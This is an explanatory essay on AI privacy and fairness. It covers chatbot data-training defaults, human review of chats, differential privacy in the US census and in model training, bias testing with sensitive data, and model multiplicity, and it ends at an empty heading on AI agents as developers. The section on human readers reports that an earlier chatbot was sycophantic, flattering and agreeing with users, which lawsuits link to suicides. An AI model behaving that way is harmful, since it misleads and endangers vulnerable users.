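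OpenAI still had the same default in August 2026. Its *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company may train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out, and that opting out covers only new conversations. If a user who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on that whole conversation.

Business customers get the opposite default: OpenAI does not train on their chats unless they opt in. Payment alone does not explain the difference, because OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* lists the paid Plus and Pro plans alongside the free one as having data sharing "enabled for you by default". The difference probably has more to do with businesses having trade secrets and lawyers than with any technical need.

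#### Does a default show consent?

OpenAI argues that real conversations make its models more accurate, capable and safe. Microsoft adds that varied conversations help its chatbot serve more languages and regions. This is a serious argument, because people who volunteer their chats may differ from other users. A company that trained only on volunteered chats might neglect the same groups whose writing is already discarded by data filters.

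The value of the data to the company does not show that users agreed to provide it. In an experiment published in 2002, Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse asked people who had completed an online health survey for permission to contact them about other surveys. When people had to tick a box to agree, 48% did so, but 96% stayed on the list when they had to tick a box to refuse. About half of those who stayed on the list by default would therefore not have ticked a box to join it. The effect may be smaller for chatbot users, because private conversations matter more than survey invitations, or larger, because many users never look at the setting.

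Under the GDPR, silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent. This helps explain why all the developers that cited the GDPR relied on legitimate interests. King and colleagues also object to OpenAI's label for the setting, "Improve the model for everyone", because they think it makes people feel guilty about refusing.

A company could instead ask each new user to choose, with neither answer preselected. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so if only 1% agreed, OpenAI could train on chats from 9 million people. It could also pay people from under-represented groups to contribute more. A start-up with 50,000 users would get only 500 volunteers at the same rate, so the case for default collection is stronger for small companies than for the six that King and colleagues studied.

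### How long to keep a conversation

Companies that keep data "indefinitely" follow different practices. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company keeps an ordinary chat until the user deletes it, then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the user's identity or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Meta said that it keeps information for as long as it needs it to provide its products, obey the law or protect its own or others' interests. OpenAI's users can therefore usually decide when to delete a chat, while Meta's wording leaves most of that decision to the company.

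Stored chats let users find old answers and let the chatbot remember their circumstances, and companies use them to investigate abuse. But the more chats a company stores, the more a data breach can expose. If someone uses a chatbot every day and the company deletes chats after 30 days, a breach will expose at most a month of conversations. If the company keeps them for five years, a breach could expose about 60 times as much, including what the person said about friends and relatives.

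A company may also have to break its own deletion schedule. In 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, and the order remained in force for several months. OpenAI told users that it might have to keep deleted chats for legal reasons. Those users were not parties to the case, and the order affected them only because OpenAI had stored their conversations. Deleting a chat also does not remove what a model has learned from it.

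### Human readers and advertisers

Users write chats to get answers, so training a model on those chats is a second use. Companies also show chats to human reviewers. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. One aim was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter users and agree with them). Lawsuits claim that this fault in an earlier model contributed to several suicides, so the review could greatly benefit vulnerable users. But users whose conversations are reviewed lose privacy, and someone who worked with the chats told Cox that users probably did not know people were reading them.

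The contractors who review ChatGPT conversations do not see usernames, and OpenAI uses software to remove personal details, though it acknowledges that some details get through. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that reviewers can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes suggests where they live. Anthropic confirmed that people review chats from users who have turned on a setting that allows it. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. King and colleagues cite an earlier case in which journalists identified at least one Meta user from chats that contractors had shared with them.

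Even if companies removed names more thoroughly, they might still not be telling users enough. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an organisation collecting people's data must tell them at that point who will receive it, even if the recipient cannot identify them. Constantin concludes that OpenAI's duty to inform users does not depend on whether a contractor could identify them. When Cox asked where it had told users about human review, OpenAI did not answer, but it pointed to a help page after the article appeared.

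OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and expanded to Britain, Japan and several other countries by August. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company selects ads using the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier responses to ads. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI argues that the income helps it offer free access, which many users would choose over a subscription. Even so, someone who asked for help planning a wedding in March may see ads in June chosen because of that conversation.

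OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says users can turn off personalised ads. It also says the company does not place ads near conversations about health or politics, or show them to people it believes are under 18. Some of these protections require further analysis of personal data. The system has to recognise sensitive conversations to keep ads away from them, and OpenAI estimates users' ages partly from the topics they discuss and the times they use ChatGPT.

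In Europe, OpenAI's privacy policy relies on consent for personalised ads. It relies on legitimate interests for generic ads, which use the current chat, location, time of day and device type (Cornelißen, 2026, *ChatGPT-Werbung*). Users will have to opt in before personalised ads begin, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. OpenAI can therefore ask people for an explicit choice about their past chats, and could do the same before training on them.

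### Agents with access to private messages

An AI agent that can read someone's email to find a flight booking or draft a reply can also read what other people have written to that person. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that several companies had planned to train AI models on private messages they obtained this way. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) calls such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and says it does not comply with the GDPR. After lengthy discussions with the regulator, the companies promised not to do it.

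An opt-out setting would not have solved this problem, because the people who wrote to the user could not change the user's settings. Suppose someone exchanges private messages with 50 people, and each has a 5% chance of connecting an agent and leaving training switched on. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. Even a careful person would have little control over whether a company trained on her messages. The companies would have gained valuable text from people who were not their customers and who received nothing in return.

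The promises about private messages apply only to training. An agent can still read other people's messages while it works for the user, and the Data Protection Commission says it will continue to examine that. The regulator has also told companies not to train on health data and other especially sensitive information unless they fully comply with the GDPR, and has secured promises from several of them. For other personal data, it reminds people of their right to opt out, but they have to find the setting themselves. It did not name the companies that had planned to train on private messages, so their users cannot tell which ones made the promise.

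## Privacy protections that affect groups unequally

A census office must report how many people live in each neighbourhood without revealing who they are. It can do this by adding random noise to the numbers, but the noise distorts figures about small groups more than figures about large ones. Someone has to decide how much accuracy the figures about small groups should lose for the sake of privacy.

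### How differential privacy works

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the standard definition in 2006. A procedure *M* for releasing information is differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible outputs *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

Adding or removing one person changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of *e*<sup>ε</sup>. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. At ε = 0.5 the factor is about 1.65, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a neighbour's record was in the data could be at most 62% sure after seeing the results.

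The usual way to protect a simple count is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which makes large errors exponentially less likely than small ones. One person changes a count by at most 1, so noise with a scale of 1/ε is enough. The typical error, measured by the standard deviation, is then √2/ε.

| ε | Largest change in probability | Standard deviation of the noise | Share of a count of 10,000 | Share of a count of 20 |
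|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 14.1 | 0.14% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 times | 2.8 | 0.03% | 14% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 0.7 | 0.007% | 3.5% |

A city planner would not notice an error of three people in a count of 10,000, but the same error could make a community of 20 appear to have lost 15% of its members. The privacy guarantee holds mathematically for every row of the table, and its proof gives no reason to prefer one row to another.

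Each additional statistic published about the same people reduces their privacy, and the ε values add up. An office that publishes many tables therefore sets a total ε, called a privacy-loss budget, and divides it among the tables. Giving more of the budget to one table makes that table more accurate and leaves less for the rest.

### The 2020 American census

The US Census Bureau must legally keep people's answers confidential. To protect them in the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses, it swapped some households' records with those of similar households in other areas. By the late 2010s this no longer looked safe. According to Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), the Bureau's own tests showed that someone could re-identify more than 52 million people in the 2010 census by linking it to commercial data.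 Households that are unusual for their area are the easiest to identify, so both weak protection and noisy figures can harm small minorities the most.

For the 2020 census, the Bureau switched to a differentially private system called TopDown. It adds noise to counts at every level from states down to blocks, then adjusts the results so that no count is negative and the smaller areas add up to the larger ones. The Bureau kept each state's total population exact, so the noise affected the detailed figures that states use to draw voting districts but not the number of seats each state received in Congress.

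A committee of senior career officials at the Census Bureau set the privacy-loss budget, ε. The Bureau's early test files used an ε of 4.0 for data on people and 0.5 for data on housing. *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) reported that the Bureau had raised these to 10.3 and 1.9. In June 2021 the Census Bureau (2021) announced the final values for the redistricting data, 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing, a total of 19.61.

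News Center Maine reported that the demographer Steven Ruggles, who had criticised earlier versions as inaccurate, now objected that such a high ε would give little privacy. His objection is hard to dispute as a point about the formal guarantee, because the limit it sets, *e*<sup>19.61</sup>, is about 330 million. The Bureau used a variant of the definition that also allows a tiny chance of exceeding the limit. But that figure describes the worst case, in which an attacker uses every published number at once. Each statistic used only part of the budget, so real attacks may succeed far less often than the guarantee allows.

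#### Small and minority populations

The National Congress of American Indians (2021) had the opposite worry, telling the Census Bureau that inaccurate data could have an "unacceptable impact" on tribal nations. *Recommendations to the Census Bureau from the National Advisory Committee* (2021) warned that seemingly minor errors could have "dire consequences" for small tribal communities, and asked the Bureau to consider how governments use the figures to allocate money and draw districts.

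The Bureau responded by raising the privacy-loss budget, and allocated most of the increase to total population and to race and ethnicity for areas larger than a block. It also changed how the system handles tribal areas. It refused requests for nearly perfect figures for single blocks, because that level of accuracy would have made the privacy protection unworkable.

The US Census Bureau's accuracy target for its 2020 census data prioritized the largest racial or ethnic group in each area. According to the California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy*, that group's share of the population had to be within 5 percentage points of its true value at least 95% of the time in any area of 500 or more people. This target suits the drawing of voting districts, but it sets no limit on the error for, for example, 40 Native American residents of a mostly white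 town of 1,000, or for anyone in a village of 300.

Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods*, made the first independent assessment of the new system, using 2010 census data that the Bureau had put through it. The average error in a block's total population was 4.9 people, and half of all inhabited blocks had 23 people or fewer. Errors in larger areas were mostly small. Even at block level, the noise was no larger than the census's ordinary errors, since missing or miscounting people already causes an average error of about 5.5.

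The old published figures were not exact, though critics often treated them as such when comparing the new figures with them. Swapping left each block's total population unchanged but altered its racial make-up, and Kenny and colleagues found swapping and TopDown about equally accurate for racial groups. *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (2025) found that swapping biases some statistics in the opposite direction from TopDown, which makes the older figures a poor baseline.

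The errors were larger for some groups than others, partly because of how the census codes ethnicity. It records Hispanic origin separately from race, and TopDown adds noise to the count for each combination. Non-Hispanic white people are one combination, but the Hispanic total is the sum of many, including Hispanic white and Hispanic Black people. If nine counts each have independent noise with a standard deviation of 2.8, the noise in their sum has a standard deviation of about 8.5. Later adjustments remove much of this noise, but Kenny and colleagues still found larger errors for Hispanic and multiracial people. Different categories would have distributed the errors differently across groups, even with the same ε.

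Many tribes lost more from the Bureau's minimum population sizes for detailed tables than from noise. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *New 2020 census rules make it harder to navigate Native American data*, about 80% of the tribal groups that used to receive full demographic data would no longer get ages broken down by sex. Raising ε would not restore the tables the Bureau withholds under these minimums.

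### Plans for 2030

On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned all use of noise. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) makes "coarsening", such as rounding or wider age bands, the preferred method, and allows the Bureau to withhold figures only as a last resort. The ban also covers swapping, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), so the Bureau cannot return to its 2010 method. The Bureau plans to release sample data for public comment in mid-2027.

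The department argues that noise made people trust the statistics less, which is a reasonable concern, but coarsening has the same unequal effect as noise. Rounding to the nearest 10 can change a count by 5, which is 0.05% of 10,000 but 25% of 20, and it reduces a count of four people to zero. The Census Bureau accepts that the new methods can reduce detail, especially for small areas and groups. John Abowd, the bureau's former chief scientist, who led the move to differential privacy, told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find the 2030 redistricting data unusable, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

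Coarsening also doesn't guarantee privacy when someone combines the published tables. If exact figures show 412 people of Korean origin in a county and 411 in a school district that covers all the county except one farm, anyone can work out that one person of Korean origin lives on the farm.

Noncitizens could face worse than embarrassment if their census answers were exposed. The Center for Renewing America, a conservative think tank quoted by the Georgetown University Center for Children and Families, complained that differential privacy would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even if the census asked about citizenship. The Georgetown center infers that one goal of the ban is to help identify noncitizens. The think tank's complaint cannot establish the department's motive, but it suggests that noise would protect noncitizens from being identified through their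 answers.

### Training a model privately

Developers can apply the same definition to a trained model instead of a table. In 2016 Martín Abadi and colleagues at Google published what became the standard method:

1. For each example in a small batch, software works out how to change the model's parameters to improve its answer on that example.
2. It "clips" each change, shrinking any that exceeds a fixed size.
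3. It adds the clipped changes together, along with random noise.
4. It updates the model with the noisy total, and repeats the process with another batch.

Clipping limits how much any one person can influence the model, and noise hides the remaining influence. Together they make it much harder for the model to memorise details such as a phone number. But the largest changes to the model, which clipping reduces the most, often come from examples that the model handles badly, and many of those examples belong to groups with little training data.

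Suppose a model trains on a batch of 100 examples. It already does well on 90 majority examples, and each pushes one parameter up by 0.2, a total of 18. It does badly on 10 minority examples, and each pushes the parameter down by 5, a total of 50. Without clipping, the parameter moves down by 32, which helps the minority. If clipping limits each example's push to 1, the minority's total shrinks to 10 while the majority's stays at 18. The parameter then moves up by 8, and the model does even worse on the minority. Noise adds to the problem because it can easily hide a pattern that only a few examples share.

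In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that training with differential privacy can reduce a model's accuracy more for some groups than for others. A gender classifier lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones, and a sentiment classifier lost more on tweets in African American English than on other tweets. The losses tended to be largest for groups on which an ordinary model was already less accurate.

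Later researchers confirmed the effect and found that it depends only partly on a group's size. In 2021, Cuong Tran, My Dinh and Ferdinando Fioretto showed that the effect also depends on how much a group's examples change the model during training and how close they lie to its decision boundary. A large group can therefore be disadvantaged too if its examples are hard to classify.

In 2022, Maria Esipova and colleagues traced much of this damage to the way clipping changes the direction of an update, and reduced it by scaling every change down by the same factor. In the example above, dividing every change by 5 leaves 3.6 up and 10 down, so the parameter still moves in the direction the minority needs. However, the scaling weakens the signal while the amount of noise stays the same.

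More data and pretraining also help. Paul Mangold and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for a broad class of models, the difference in fairness between private and ordinary training shrinks as the number of examples grows. In the same year, Leonard Berrada and colleagues at Google DeepMind took models pretrained on other images and trained them privately on medical scans. The models were nearly as accurate as ordinarily trained ones, with no larger gaps between demographic groups. This is the best evidence that the 2019 result is not inevitable. Part of the privacy problem remains, because the guarantee covers only the patients' scans, not the pretraining images.

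### When nobody records race

Privacy can also conflict with fairness before any training starts, and the census is again the clearest recent case. In September 2026, the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed restricting demographic questions in 2030, on the grounds that the count should be "colorblind". Tang (2026), in *Under Trump, census eyes sweeping plan to omit immigrants, race data*, notes that the census has asked about race since 1790. The Georgetown University Center for Children and Families says the Bureau's reasons include the privacy of sensitive information, but objects that inequalities in voting, employment and health would become harder to find. The public had submitted 149,928 comments by the 2 November deadline, according to the campaign site Hands Off Our Census (2026). The Bureau must send Congress its list of topics by April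 2027.

Developers face the same choice on a smaller scale. Researchers needed the hospital's records of patients' race to prove that the hospital algorithm disadvantaged Black patients. Without those records, a developer could have truthfully said that the system did not use race, but would have had no way to find out whether it disadvantaged Black patients. American lenders are often in this position, because the law mostly forbids them to ask for an applicant's race unless the loan is a mortgage.

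#### What European law allows

The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and a few other matters. In 2023 Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that the regulation bars most organisations from using such data to test an AI system for discrimination. Data about sex and age do not get this extra protection, so a developer can usually test for bias against women more easily than for bias against Muslims or disabled people.

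The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, process sensitive data when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias (Article 10(5)). Providers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also secure the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed it.

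The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals of November 2025 moved this permission to a new Article 4a, extended it to other AI systems and to organisations that only use AI, and weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The AI Act changes were in a separate bill from the GDPR changes that are still under negotiation. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to keep a wider scope but restore the word "strictly". Even with the permission, a company that never asked its customers about their religion has to ask them now to get the data, and they may reasonably wonder why.

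#### Estimating the missing attribute

Developers can estimate people's race instead of asking for it. American regulators and lenders have done this using surname and address, starting with the racial mix of people who share the surname and adjusting it for the neighbourhood. The figures for surnames and neighbourhoods both come from the census, so dropping the census question on race would eventually undermine this method too.

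Wrong guesses about which group people belong to can hide part of a bias. Suppose two equally large groups have false positive rates of 20% and 10%, and the guesses put a random fifth of each group in the other one. The measured rates will be 18% and 12%, so a gap of 10 percentage points will look like 6.

Guessing people's race can also exaggerate a bias, as Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues explained in 2019. A lender might refuse 30% of 500 Black applicants from a poor, mostly Black district, 14% of 500 Black applicants from elsewhere, and 12% of 4,000 white applicants. The true refusal rates are 22% for Black applicants and 12% for white applicants. If the guessing method identifies only the first 500 as Black and counts everyone else as white, the measured rates are 30% and 12.2%, and the gap grows from 10 points to nearly 18. A developer cannot tell whether the guesses overstate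 or understate the gap without knowing some people's actual race.

Inferring people's sensitive traits instead of asking about them still raises privacy problems. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information which indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation is sensitive data. A company that infers its customers' ethnicity also creates a record that they did not choose to provide and that may be wrong.

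#### Leaving the data with someone else

Michael Veale and Reuben Binns proposed in 2017 that a trusted third party could hold the sensitive data and run the tests, so that the developer sees only the results. Cryptographers have designed versions in which no single party sees everyone's answers. But under the AI Act's conditions, a developer that collects sensitive data may not pass it on, so the third party would probably have to collect it directly and find its own legal basis.

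Airbnb, the home-rental company, tried a version of this in the United States, including guests unless they opted out. An outside contractor recorded guests' apparent race from their profile photographs and first names, and Airbnb's analysts worked with the results separately from guests' accounts. In 2021, guests who appeared to be Black succeeded in 91.4% of their attempts to book, compared with 94.1% for guests who appeared to be white. The contractor must sometimes have misjudged how guests would describe themselves, but perceived race was the right thing to measure because hosts also see only a name and a photograph. It would be the wrong measure for a hospital algorithm that doesn't use images of patients' faces.

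A developer could also ask a sample of volunteers for their ethnicity or health information instead of recording everyone's. This exposes far fewer people, but the estimated error rates are again least reliable for small groups. If the system flags 10 of 100 minority volunteers who should not be flagged, the false positive rate for that minority could plausibly be between about 5% and 18%, even if the volunteers are typical of their group.

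## How much depends on developers rather than data

The hospital algorithm shows that one choice of target can do a great deal of harm. But a single case can't show how much harm comes from choices in general, because each system has only one set of developers and one set of records. To separate the effect of the developers from that of the records, researchers have to hold one fixed and vary the other, and few have tried. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *‘It wasn’t me’*, point out that little is known about how programmers' personal characteristics affect their design choices.

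### An experiment on 400 engineers

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked each of about 400 machine-learning engineers to write a program that predicts people's maths scores from the biographical details on a job application. Most were attending a university bootcamp, and the rest were freelancers. The data came from an international test of adults' skills, so the researchers knew everyone's real score. Each program then made predictions for 20,000 new people, for a total of 8.2 million predictions.

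The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups:

- One group received biased training data. An abstract of the experiment, also called *Biased Programmers?* (2020), describes this as a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths.
- Another received representative data.
- A third received the biased data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
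- The last received the biased data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free guide to correcting for an unrepresentative sample.

The researchers also varied the rewards for good predictions within each group. To test for bias, they compared predictions with real scores and ran a gender-swap test, in which a program rated two candidates who were identical except for gender. The comparison with real scores matters because a program that ignores gender always passes the swap test, even if it underrates women through a proxy such as occupation.

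Biased data caused most of the bias, but about a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working longer and responding more to rewards when their data was good. The reminder made programs more accurate, mainly by making their errors less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not understand it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

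Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female engineers, minority engineers or those with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. The evidence is weak for some groups, since only about 5% of the engineers, or roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino.

Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, especially engineers of the same gender. If each engineer's program is typically off by 10 points, averaging two programs whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 reduces the typical error only to 9.5 points, while averaging two whose errors are uncorrelated reduces it to 7.1. A mixed team could therefore make better predictions even if its members are individually no less biased than other engineers.

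The design could not test the decisions that come before programming, because the researchers had already chosen the goal and the target and assigned the data. The target was also unusually good, because a maths test measures maths fairly directly. If they had chosen hospital costs instead, nearly all the programs would probably have shared the hospital algorithm's bias, and the bias would have looked like a fault in the data.

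### 61,440 versions of one model

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, did the reverse. They kept the dataset and the target fixed and varied what a developer does with them. Their method, multiverse analysis, comes from psychology, where researchers use it to check whether a result depends on how someone happened to analyse the data. The task was to predict which Americans on low incomes have public health insurance, using census survey data. It has five steps:

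1. List the design decisions, including those that developers usually make without considering an alternative.
2. Give each decision a few plausible options.
3. Train a model for every possible combination of options.
4. Give each model a fairness score. Here the score was the largest gap between any two racial groups in either the true positive rate (the share of insured people correctly identified) or the false positive rate, whichever gap was larger. A score of 0 means equalised odds, and 1 is the worst possible result.
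5. Calculate how much of the variation in the scores each decision explains, alone and in combination with others.

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Whether the model may use race, sex, both or neither | 4 |
| Which racial groups to drop from the training data | 5 |
| Whether to rescale numbers | 2 |
| How to group ages | 4 |
| How to group incomes | 4 |
| How to turn ordered categories into numbers | 2 |
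| Type of model | 4 |
| How to divide people between training and testing | 4 |
| Cut-off for the final prediction | 3 |

Multiplying the options gives 61,440 combinations. The fairness scores ranged from 0 to 1. Their correlation with accuracy was only 0.19, so differences in accuracy account for about 4% of the variation in fairness. A developer could often have chosen a much fairer model that performed about as well. However, some of the good scores mean little, because a useless model that gives everyone the same answer satisfies equalised odds perfectly.

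How developers split people between training and testing explained 37.5% of the variation. They can split people at random or keep the proportions of insured people, racial groups, or both the same in each part. The cut-off explained another 8.1%, and the interaction between the split and the cut-off, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other, explained 31.3%. A cut-off at the top 10% of scores gave the least fair models when the split preserved the proportion of insured people, but the fairest on average with any other split. Whether the model could use race or sex explained at most about 0.5% by itself.

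Few developers would see splitting a dataset as a decision about fairness. These shares depend on which decisions and options Simson and colleagues included, and the researchers do not claim that the same decisions would matter most in another system.

### Fairness hacking

In a second study, Simson and colleagues kept the same models and changed only how they measured fairness. They could compare each racial group separately or merge everyone who was not white into one group, and they could keep or exclude the groups that the developer had dropped from the training data. They could also test the model on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as residents of San Francisco or US citizens. These choices give 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to evaluate the same predictions.

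For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst of the 28 scores differed by at least 0.9. One model, chosen because its scores varied by a typical amount, scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another. A dishonest developer could report only the perfect score, a practice Simson and colleagues call fairness hacking.

Very small groups probably explain much of this range. The smallest racial group made up 0.01% of the data, and the fairness score depends on the largest gap between any two groups. Suppose a model correctly identifies 90% of insured people in every larger group, false positive rates are equal, and the test data contains one insured person from the smallest group. If the model misses that person, the group's true positive rate is 0% and the score is 0.9. If it identifies them, the rate is 100% and the score is 0.1. An evaluator could also avoid the 0.9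 score by merging the smallest group with others, or by testing only in a city where none of its members live.

Small groups may also explain why the split between training and testing mattered so much, since the split determines which of their few members are in the test data. The researchers repeated the first study five times with different random splits and got similar results, but the same tiny groups were there each time, so this explanation is still possible. Nobody has tested how much of the range would remain if every group had, for example, at least 100 people in the test data.

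The study by Simson and colleagues gives strong evidence that someone can manipulate a fairness score, and weaker evidence that routine design choices make a large difference to large numbers of people. Leaving out small groups would make the scores steadier but hide any harm to those groups. Publishing all 28 scores with the number of people in each group would be more honest. Repeating the full study takes a lot of computation, but they found that a random 1% of the combinations, about 600 models, was enough to identify the most important decisions.

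### Can both studies be right?

Cowgill and colleagues attribute most of the bias to the data, while Simson and colleagues find huge differences between models built from the same data. These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the two studies draw the line between data and developers differently. Simson and colleagues count a developer's choice to drop a racial group from the training data as a design decision. If someone else removed the group before an engineer received the dataset, the engineer has biased data in Cowgill and colleagues' terms.

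The two studies also varied different things. In the insurance study, the choice of cut-off accounts for about 39% of the variation once its interaction with the split is included, but the engineers in the experiment predicted a maths score and never had to choose a cut-off. The experiment compared engineers by who they were and what advice they had received. Men and women who learned the same methods may well use the same default settings, so the defaults could matter a great deal even though the engineers' gender does not.

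No single percentage can measure how much of the harm depends on developers rather than data, because developers' decisions interact with the data. Suppose skewed data and a strict cut-off would each create a gap of 2 percentage points between two groups on their own, but together they create a gap of 12. Either fixing the data or changing the cut-off would remove 10 of the 12 points, so 83% of the gap could be attributed to the data or, equally, to the cut-off.

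The experiment suggests that, for a fixed task, a company will reduce bias more by getting better data than by reminding its engineers about bias or hiring different engineers. Someone in the company still has to decide to get better data and pay for it.

### Equally accurate models

Developers often defend an unequal result by saying that the most accurate model produced it. This defence is weaker if several models are equally accurate, which is known as model multiplicity. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) uses the term predictive multiplicity for cases where such models make conflicting predictions about the same person. If two models are each wrong about 10 of 100 loan applicants and have no errors in common, the answer for 20 applicants depends on which model the lender uses.

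Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how much predictions depend on which model developers choose. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Staff use its scores in evaluations that judges consider when deciding on parole. The researchers built 78 possible replacements with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. On average, two of these models agreed on 91% of predictions. Nearly 70% of the 1,881 people in the test got the same prediction from all 78 models, but for the other 560 or so, the prediction depended on the model.

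The type of model also affected how evenly errors fell across groups. In the test data, a simple points system and a more complex method called CatBoost were about equally good at telling reoffenders from others, but the largest gap in false positive rates between groups was 2.5 percentage points for the points system and 11.4 for CatBoost. In the training data, the gap was 30.1 for the points system and 17.8 for CatBoost, so a developer who compared them there would have expected CatBoost's errors to be more even.

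Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces. Compared with the ordinary points system, this cut the false positive rate from 43% to 28% but raised the false negative rate from 17% to 31%. They argue that the law should resolve doubt in the inmate's favour. Someone more worried about future victims could use the highest score instead.

#### When to stop looking

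Model multiplicity has legal consequences in the United States. A lender, landlord or employer may be liable for disparate impact if it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that serves its business equally well. Retraining a model with a different random starting point may produce such an alternative, but a company could repeat this indefinitely.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for when a company can stop training new models. It can stop when training another model would cost at least as much as the expected reduction in the gap in selection rates is worth to the company. If training costs $200 and the company values each percentage point of reduction at $10,000, it can stop once the expected reduction falls to 0.02 points. If it values each point at only $1,000, it can stop at 0.2. The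 company cannot know the expected reduction exactly, so the method calculates an upper limit that is very likely to hold, which the company could show to a court.

In tests on credit and housing data, a short search was enough. After about 60 models, each new one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than 10. But the company chooses *b*, so one that cares little about the gap can justify a very short search. Random retraining also cannot reveal a better target or a missing source of data.

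### How companies choose

American lenders have had to deal with these questions for longer than most. Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026). Every regulated lender they heard about had a team responsible for preventing discrimination, and most participants said fear of regulators' inspections was the main reason the work got done.

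The searches varied widely. Most companies removed one input at a time and retrained the model. A few built thousands of candidates and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. Some would accept no loss of performance at all, and one participant recalled modellers arguing that a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure was meaningful. Another pointed out that companies may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, yet refuse to give up the same amount to reduce a disparity. The fairness team could advise, but business executives usually made the final decision.

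Some lenders also made the search harder by keeping information from the people who build the models. American law forbids lenders from basing decisions on race, and many companies fear that using racial data to correct a model would break that rule. At some companies, modellers could not see the results of the bias tests. One engineer described colleagues who had to change a model without knowing what was wrong with it.

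The government has since weakened the system these interviews describe. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the regulators that inspect lenders, has removed disparate impact from its main fair-lending rule, although courts have consistently found that the underlying law prohibits disparate impact. If participants were right about what motivated their employers, some lenders will now search less.

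Practice is looser outside lending. Boufaied (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners and found that teams handled fairness inconsistently and often gave it low priority. Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, asked 11 people who build, market or sell AI agents to discuss hypothetical dilemmas, such as software that schedules shifts in a way that disadvantages one group. Most participants rarely mentioned values such as fairness or privacy, and many reasoned from the law, company policy or what customers want. One software engineer asked whether a note-taking program would be at fault if someone used it to plan a robbery.

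For *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola interviewed 25 people at a Brazilian software company about early warning signs of bias. Some described shortcuts, such as training a system only on pictures of people against a plain background, which makes it less reliable in a crowded shopping centre. Participants also saw teams of similar people as a warning sign, and one said that diverse teams are less likely to introduce bias. Cowgill and colleagues found no such difference in individual engineers' code. Both could be right if diversity helps mainly when a team decides together whom a product is for and what to test, since the engineers in Cowgill's experiment did not make those decisions.

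### When the developer is an AI agent

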